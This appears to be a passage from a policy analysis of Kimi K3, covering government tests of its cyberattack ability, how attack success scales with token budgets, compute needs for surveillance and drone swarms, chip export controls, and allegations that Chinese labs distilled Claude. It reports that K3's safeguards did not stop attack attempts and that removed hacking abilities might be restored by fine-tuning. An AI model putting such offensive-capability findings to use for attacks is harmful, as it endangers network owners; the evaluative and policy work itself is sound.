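Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rests mainly on two tests.

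ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It scores how far the model gets toward arbitrary code execution, which would let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

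| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, but that is less than half the work because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains.

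UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that the attack could be completed. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The estimate of K3's overall ability is also uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

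The comparison may make K3 look less useful to criminals than it is. The agencies switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, which the public can't do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Public models have also improved since, as Lee's Firefox experiment with GLM 5.3 suggests. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to publish. Someone might be able to restore them by fine-tuning the model.

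### What a larger token budget buys

For a skilled attacker with one target, the important question is whether more compute would make up for a weaker model. AISI and the security company Irregular found that it helps, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points:

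- Success rate ≈ a + b × log2(tokens)

The values of a and b depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the token count, so b is about 5.4. Reaching 55 percent would take 1.25 billion tokens, if the pattern continued that far.

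The hardest tasks gain the most from a large token budget. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same rate on 14-hour tasks. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent generally uses millions of tokens on a job that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work.

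These budgets still require little money and few chips. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If an attempt with 100 million tokens cost $120 and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $1,200. One such attempt with K3 takes at most 2.1 × 10^19 operations, about the same as fine-tuning Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens.

Most of this evidence comes from closed models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) details AISI's experiments, which used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models made better use of large compute budgets than older ones, so a weaker public model may gain less. AISI also told each model when it had succeeded. Attackers can often tell when they have succeeded too, for instance when an exploit gives them control of a machine.

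The best evidence on small public models comes from an older paper, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which tested Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on hacking puzzles. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7 percent of one set on the first try and 9.6 percent within two tries. If every puzzle had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have solved 14.8 percent within two tries. The model mostly solved the same puzzles again, so repeated tries help less than they would under those assumptions. Fine-tuning helped more than a second try. It raised the first-try score from 2 percent to 7.7 percent, while a second try raised the original model's score only to 3 percent.

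*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which covers K3 among other models, found that success on offensive tasks rose with spending, though unevenly. On a defensive test of investigating security logs, extra spending barely improved results, because agents often kept searching after missing the key clue. This gives some reason to doubt that defenders can win by running more copies of a model, though it is only one test.

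Knowledge of the target can matter as much as compute. In *RangeFactory* (2026), K3 completed 15.4 percent of simulated three-stage attacks when it had the least information about the task and 55.7 percent when it had the most. Adding machines to the surrounding network had only a moderate effect on success but increased the time an attack took by 71 to 84 percent.

### One victim or thousands

A shortage of chips limits someone attacking many networks more than someone attacking one. In AISI's example, cutting an attacker's tokens from 50 million to 5 million would lower the chance of success from 30 to about 12 percent. A patient attacker could avoid that drop by taking ten times as long. But someone who attacks as many networks as possible in a month would reach only a tenth as many.

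Mass attackers also have less reason to use a lot of compute on each victim. If an attacker uses 2 million tokens per target and succeeds 5 percent of the time, each success takes an average of 40 million tokens. Using 50 million tokens per target with a 30 percent success rate raises that average to 167 million. An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are would do better to try many targets briefly and take the easy ones.

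Chip controls therefore hardly limit attacks on a single target by anyone who can rent or own one good system. K3 failed to take full control of V8 in any of 41 tasks, which suggests that the model's ability is the main obstacle. Larger campaigns need more hardware. Ten thousand attempts like those in the network test would take 2.1 × 10^23 operations. The smallest H100 system that can run K3 has 32 chips and would need about 75 days at peak speed to complete them. The actual time could be several times longer, or shorter if the system reuses text it has already processed. Controls could slow down such a campaign by a group in a restricted country, but a group elsewhere could rent more chips.

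AISI could settle much of this by testing K3 on networks with active defenders, at budgets of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. If the success rate stopped rising after 100 million tokens, extra chips would help only attackers who want to hit more targets. If it kept rising, chip controls would also give well-defended targets some protection, at least against attackers who need to act quickly.

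### Surveillance and drone swarms

Puri accepts that compute controls help against threats that clearly grow more severe with scale, such as mass surveillance and automated drone swarms. How much the controls help depends on what the operator wants the AI to do.

Suppose a state wants to monitor its citizens in one of three ways. It could use a 27-billion-parameter public model to read 5,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. It could use a simple vision program to recognize objects in one image a second from each of a million cameras, assuming 80 billion operations per image, which is Puri's figure for a self-driving car. Or it could use the public model to interpret each of those images, assuming 250 tokens per image.

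| Kind of surveillance | H100s needed at peak speed |
|---|---|
| Reading the messages of 100 million people | about 310 |
| Recognizing objects on a million cameras | 80 |
| Interpreting every image with a general model | 13,500 |

Real systems don't run at peak speed, so they would need perhaps three times as many chips. Even then, a state could read everyone's messages with fewer H100s than the 4,000 to 6,400 that one smuggling network could have moved. Interpreting all the video would take far more, although the state could greatly reduce the number by using the simple program first and sending only suspicious images to the larger model.

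Chip controls therefore limit the most demanding kinds of mass surveillance, and only in states without enough chips of their own. A good test would measure how many messages or camera feeds one Chinese-made chip can process at the accuracy a police force needs. Multiplying that figure by the number of such chips a state owns would show how many it can already monitor.

Drone swarms are weaker evidence than they seem that serious harm needs much compute. Each drone can carry its own small computer, so total computing rises with the size of the swarm, but no single chip has to be powerful. At 30 images a second, the same vision program needs 2.4 trillion operations a second, less than 1 percent of what a chip at the export limit can do. Ten thousand drones would together need about as much computing power as 24 H100s. Controls on advanced chips would not stop an army from equipping such a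 swarm, although broader bans on electronics might. The controls would matter more if the swarm depended on a large model in a data center to plan and coordinate its movements. Engineers could test for this by flying the same mission with and without a link to such a model and comparing how many drones reach their targets.

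## Whether chip controls slow the next public release

Chip controls may affect when somebody publishes a stronger model than Kimi K3, though they cannot recall K3 itself. K3 never took full control of Chrome's V8 in the government tests, but a later model might, and the laboratory that trains it will need a large cluster. Delaying that training would protect people even from attackers the controls don't restrict, such as a criminal group in Europe with one good server, because they also have to wait for the release.

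If chip controls delay the next public release, they give defenders more time to adapt by lengthening the open-weight lag, which is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. How much the controls contribute depends on how long the lag is and what causes it.

### How long the lag is

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap since January had been four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index.

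The index puts models on a single scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. It builds on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. A computer then finds the values that best fit the known scores:

- Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The gap in points is the difference in ability between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. The gap in months is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current ability.

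The gap in points and the gap in months can change separately. An 8-point gap that equals four months means the frontier was rising by about 2 points a month. If closed models began to improve by 4 points a month, the same 8-point gap would equal only two months, although public models would be just as far behind in ability.

Most later estimates of the lag are longer, but they cover particular abilities or different sets of tests. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, depending on the measure. The institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, so its estimate does not include K3.

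| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Understanding furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Another method measures the time from when a closed model first passes a certain score on a benchmark to when an open-weight model passes the same score. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, this method gives a current lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around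 the release of R1 and has grown since.

Developers of open-weight models may have trained on the public questions or very similar ones, which would make their models look better than they are. But the private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose set-ups sometimes slightly reduce performance, and some closed developers have had access to questions that were supposed to be private. The method also leaves out every score that no open-weight model has reached yet. For misuse, the longer lag estimates are probably the better guide, because real targets are unlike published test questions.

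### How much of the lag could come from chips

Chinese laboratories now produce the best open-weight models, so the lag largely reflects how far they trail the American leaders. Suppose that a laboratory always has 1/k of the leader's compute. Suppose also that the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor of G each year. Then:

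- Lag in years = log k / log G

The national shares of AI compute, 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, make k about 7.2. Multiplying the yearly growth in training budgets (3.5-fold), chip performance per dollar (1.49-fold) and the efficiency of methods (tenfold, Ho's best guess) makes G about 52, and the lag comes out at six months. With Ho's full range for methods, it runs from 4 to 10 months. (A laboratory with a tenth of the compute waited a year in the earlier calculation, which assumed that only better software could close the gap. Here its own chip supply keeps growing too.)

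The result fits the measured lags surprisingly well, but this could be a coincidence. National shares of compute are a poor guide to how much one laboratory has, and they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls also explain only part of the difference in compute, because American companies would probably outspend Chinese ones without them. If, without the controls, Chinese laboratories would have had a third as much compute as American ones, the lag would have been a little over three months, and the controls would account for a little under three of the six months.

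### Signs of scarcity and signs of keeping up

Chinese companies behave as if chips are scarce. Some have rented computing power abroad to train their models (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions in July 2026. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out that start-ups with few chips have trouble serving users and training the next model at the same time (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

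Yet these companies have kept releasing strong models. According to Uren, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first in a test of building websites. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes that K3 came close to the leading American systems with comparatively limited computing resources.

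The larger Chinese companies have plenty of money and are developing their own chips. Chan reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). In September, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China.

The United States had also relaxed some of its restrictions. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications case by case for selling China chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB a second, if the exporter met certain conditions. These chips include NVIDIA's H200, whose processing performance is far above the 4,800 limit. Chinese progress in 2026 therefore doesn't show what laboratories could do under a strict ban.

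### The allegations about Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, using an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, which he distinguished from legitimate distillation. NVIDIA and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nearly a week later, neither had publicly addressed the claim about chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

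Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option. China rejected the accusations and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

A White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work for its Kimi model. Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked in reply that, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

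Xia's dates omit June 9 to June 12, when Fable was also public before the government's order took it offline. Counting those days moves the earliest possible start to 36 days before K3's launch, which is still very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch. It might be enough time to use Fable's answers in the last stage of training, after the main run. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

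Outside experts mostly doubted that distillation explained K3's quality. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim, and some to K3's technical innovations. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who didn't think the model's performance "can be explained away by distillation". Ball's view deserves some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would gain from the opposite conclusion. Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated, and expects it to matter less as training methods change.

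### What Anthropic has reported

The evidence that Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude at all is stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting the 16 million exchanges that Stout cites, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A laboratory can therefore begin learning from a closed model almost as soon as it comes out. None of the three companies had answered the accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

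In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say distillation makes development faster and cheaper. But as EconoTimes observes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall.

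*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, over four times as many examples as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, as R1's examples did, Moonshot collected 17 billion tokens. That could teach a model a good deal about programming or using tools, but it is only about 0.1 percent of the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. Claude's answers can't replace the main training run, for which Moonshot still needs many chips.

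Some campaigns may have been much larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another site's news story, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. If those exchanges were the same length, they would equal about 5 percent of K2's training text.

There is also some evidence that someone has distilled Anthropic's newest generation of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. In October the company announced new defenses, and early evidence suggested they had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). If that reduction lasts, and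 if distillation has been important to Chinese progress, the open-weight lag should grow.

### Two ways to read the case

If Kratsios is right about the chips, critics can say the controls failed, because a Chinese laboratory, Moonshot, used some of NVIDIA's best hardware to train a model close to the frontier and then released the weights. Moonshot may not have needed much hardware. If it trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the main run took about 10^25 operations. A thousand GB300s, running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, could do that in under four months. They would fill 14 racks, out of about 21,000 that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. Moonshot probably used more tokens than that, and experiments would take more compute, but a control that fails when so few racks are diverted is hard to enforce.

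Supporters of chip controls can answer that companies don't risk sanctions to get hardware they don't need. On this reading, Moonshot used restricted chips because the alternatives were slower or too few, and better enforcement would have delayed K3. Supporters can also read distillation as a sign of scarce compute, because copying a competitor's answers helps a laboratory more when it lacks the compute to make every discovery itself. However, laboratories with plenty of compute also distill their own models.

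The two readings are partly compatible, since a control can be easy to get around and still delay a release. Choosing between them requires knowing how many restricted chips Moonshot used, when it got them, and which parts of K3's training ran on them. If most of the main training run did, the supporters' reading is more convincing. If Moonshot used the chips only for a few late experiments, K3 would have been released at nearly the same time without them.

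### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia. The United States responded that month with a rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS (2026) explained that data centers in third countries should not let companies get around existing restrictions.

The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its main parts:

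- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement applies worldwide.
- "Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, added up over the chips at one data center or at several linked ones.
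- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, whoever the data center's customers are. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sale.

The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". They must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This requirement is a limited version of the identity checks that Egan and Heim proposed. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the category for closed model weights.

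An H200 scores about 16,000 on the performance measure, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. A GB300 scores about 60,000 because it is very fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so about 200 reach it. The table shows what a data center could provide without exceeding the threshold. The training times assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed, and the last row uses AgentPerf test results.

| Job | 750 H200 chips | 200 GB300 chips |
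|---|---|---|
| Repeat Kimi K2's training | about 4 months | about 6 months |
| Train a model of K3's size on as many tokens as K2 | about 12 months | about 18 months |
| Run agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 1,050 at once | about 11,500 at once |

The threshold allows experiments, fine-tuning and a fair amount of ordinary use. It would make a frontier training run very slow, especially since the next generation of models will probably need several times more compute than K3 did. It doesn't affect chips inside China, whether Chinese companies made them or imported them.

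So far the effects have been mainly financial. Shares in one Malaysian company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Bloomberg found that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but it reported no cancellations (relayed in Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, 2026). Alibaba warned that the U.S. chip rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad.

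Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries and has not resisted. According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. Its trade minister said that operators should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government is also preparing an advisory for operators, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

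No one has yet reported that any of this has delayed a public model. Models released in early 2027 will mostly have used chips that were running before the rule. A data center that fails to get its loan now would have trained models a year or more from now.

### Whether scarcity encourages publication

Chip controls could also make a company more likely to release the weights of the models it trains. A company with enough chips for all its customers loses business when it releases its weights, because other hosts can undercut it. The loss is much smaller for a company that is already turning customers away because it lacks chips. Other hosts serve the people it couldn't, its reputation grows, and it can use its own chips for training.

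Webster lists the shortage of chips as one of several reasons why Chinese start-ups publish their models, along with attracting investors and talent. Zixuan Li, director of product at the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, told the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in November 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Li was talking about winning acceptance overseas and contributing to research. Foreign customers may hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company even if it has plenty of chips, and open weights let those customers run the model themselves.

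Companies don't have to be short of chips to publish model weights. Meta published Llama when it could buy all the chips it wanted, and Alibaba, which has its own large cloud business, published its Qwen models. Moonshot was short of chips in July 2026, but that can't be why it started publishing weights, because it had released Kimi K2 a year earlier.

Even a modest effect on publication could outweigh the delay in training. Suppose controls delay a Chinese model by three months, but the chip shortage leads the company to publish it immediately instead of keeping it closed for a year. The public then gets the weights nine months earlier than without controls. If the company would have published immediately anyway, the controls delay public access by three months. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether Chinese laboratories publish less, or later, after they acquire more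 chips.

### China's own position

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights much sooner than the United States could slow them down. It has not done so, and its statements are mixed. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some listeners concluded that Beijing had committed to open-weight models.

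Webster thinks this is a misreading. The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but that they have not decided how to balance openness and control in future.

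Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. People in China have to identify themselves to get online, and the state monitors the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely trigger. Uren also expects Beijing to lose patience with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export if they followed the rules. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group includes AI agents that serve important infrastructure, defense or core government work, and the core technologies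 of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

China's draft separates transferring a technology from giving people access to it, and would leave some digital services outside the controls on large models (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through a paid service gets only access, while someone who downloads the weights gets the model itself, so publishing weights looks more like a transfer. If Beijing treated it that way and included general-purpose models like K3, Moonshot might need permission to publish the next one. The open-weight lag could then grow for reasons unrelated to American chip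 controls.

### Separating chips from talent, money and copying

The average lag can't show what chip controls contribute, because too many other things affect it. Anthropic's new defenses and the American rule on remote access came about five weeks apart, and China may soon change its own policy. If the lag grows in 2027, people could attribute the growth to any of these changes.

Comparing companies would be more informative, since these measures affect them differently. The rule on remote access hurts companies that train on rented foreign chips, while Anthropic's defenses hurt those that relied heavily on Claude's answers. If the first group fell behind while companies that train inside China kept up, including some that had distilled Claude heavily, that would be good evidence that chips matter. The timing should also differ, because losing access to a teacher model could slow a laboratory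 within months, while losing a planned data center could slow it perhaps a year or two later.

Researchers could separate the effect of chips from the effects of talent and money by studying developers of open-weight models outside China. American and European developers can buy any chip they can afford, yet Chinese laboratories publish the best open-weight models, so access to chips is not enough by itself. A fair comparison would match laboratories with similar budgets and similarly experienced staff, and would account for the many well-funded American laboratories that keep their strongest models closed.

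If laboratories disclosed how many operations they used in training, researchers could compare Chinese models with others trained using the same number. Higher scores for a Chinese model on familiar tests, but not on new private ones, would suggest that its laboratory had copied skills from another model or trained for the tests. If the model scored higher on both, the laboratory would seem to have developed better methods, perhaps because chips were scarce.

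The most direct measure of the controls' effect would be how much more Chinese companies pay than American companies for an hour on the same restricted chip. If the two prices were nearly equal and Chinese companies could rent as many chips as they wanted, the controls would hardly be slowing their next model. If Chinese companies paid three times as much, the same training budget would buy them a third as much compute. At the growth rates used above, that would delay a laboratory by a little over three months.
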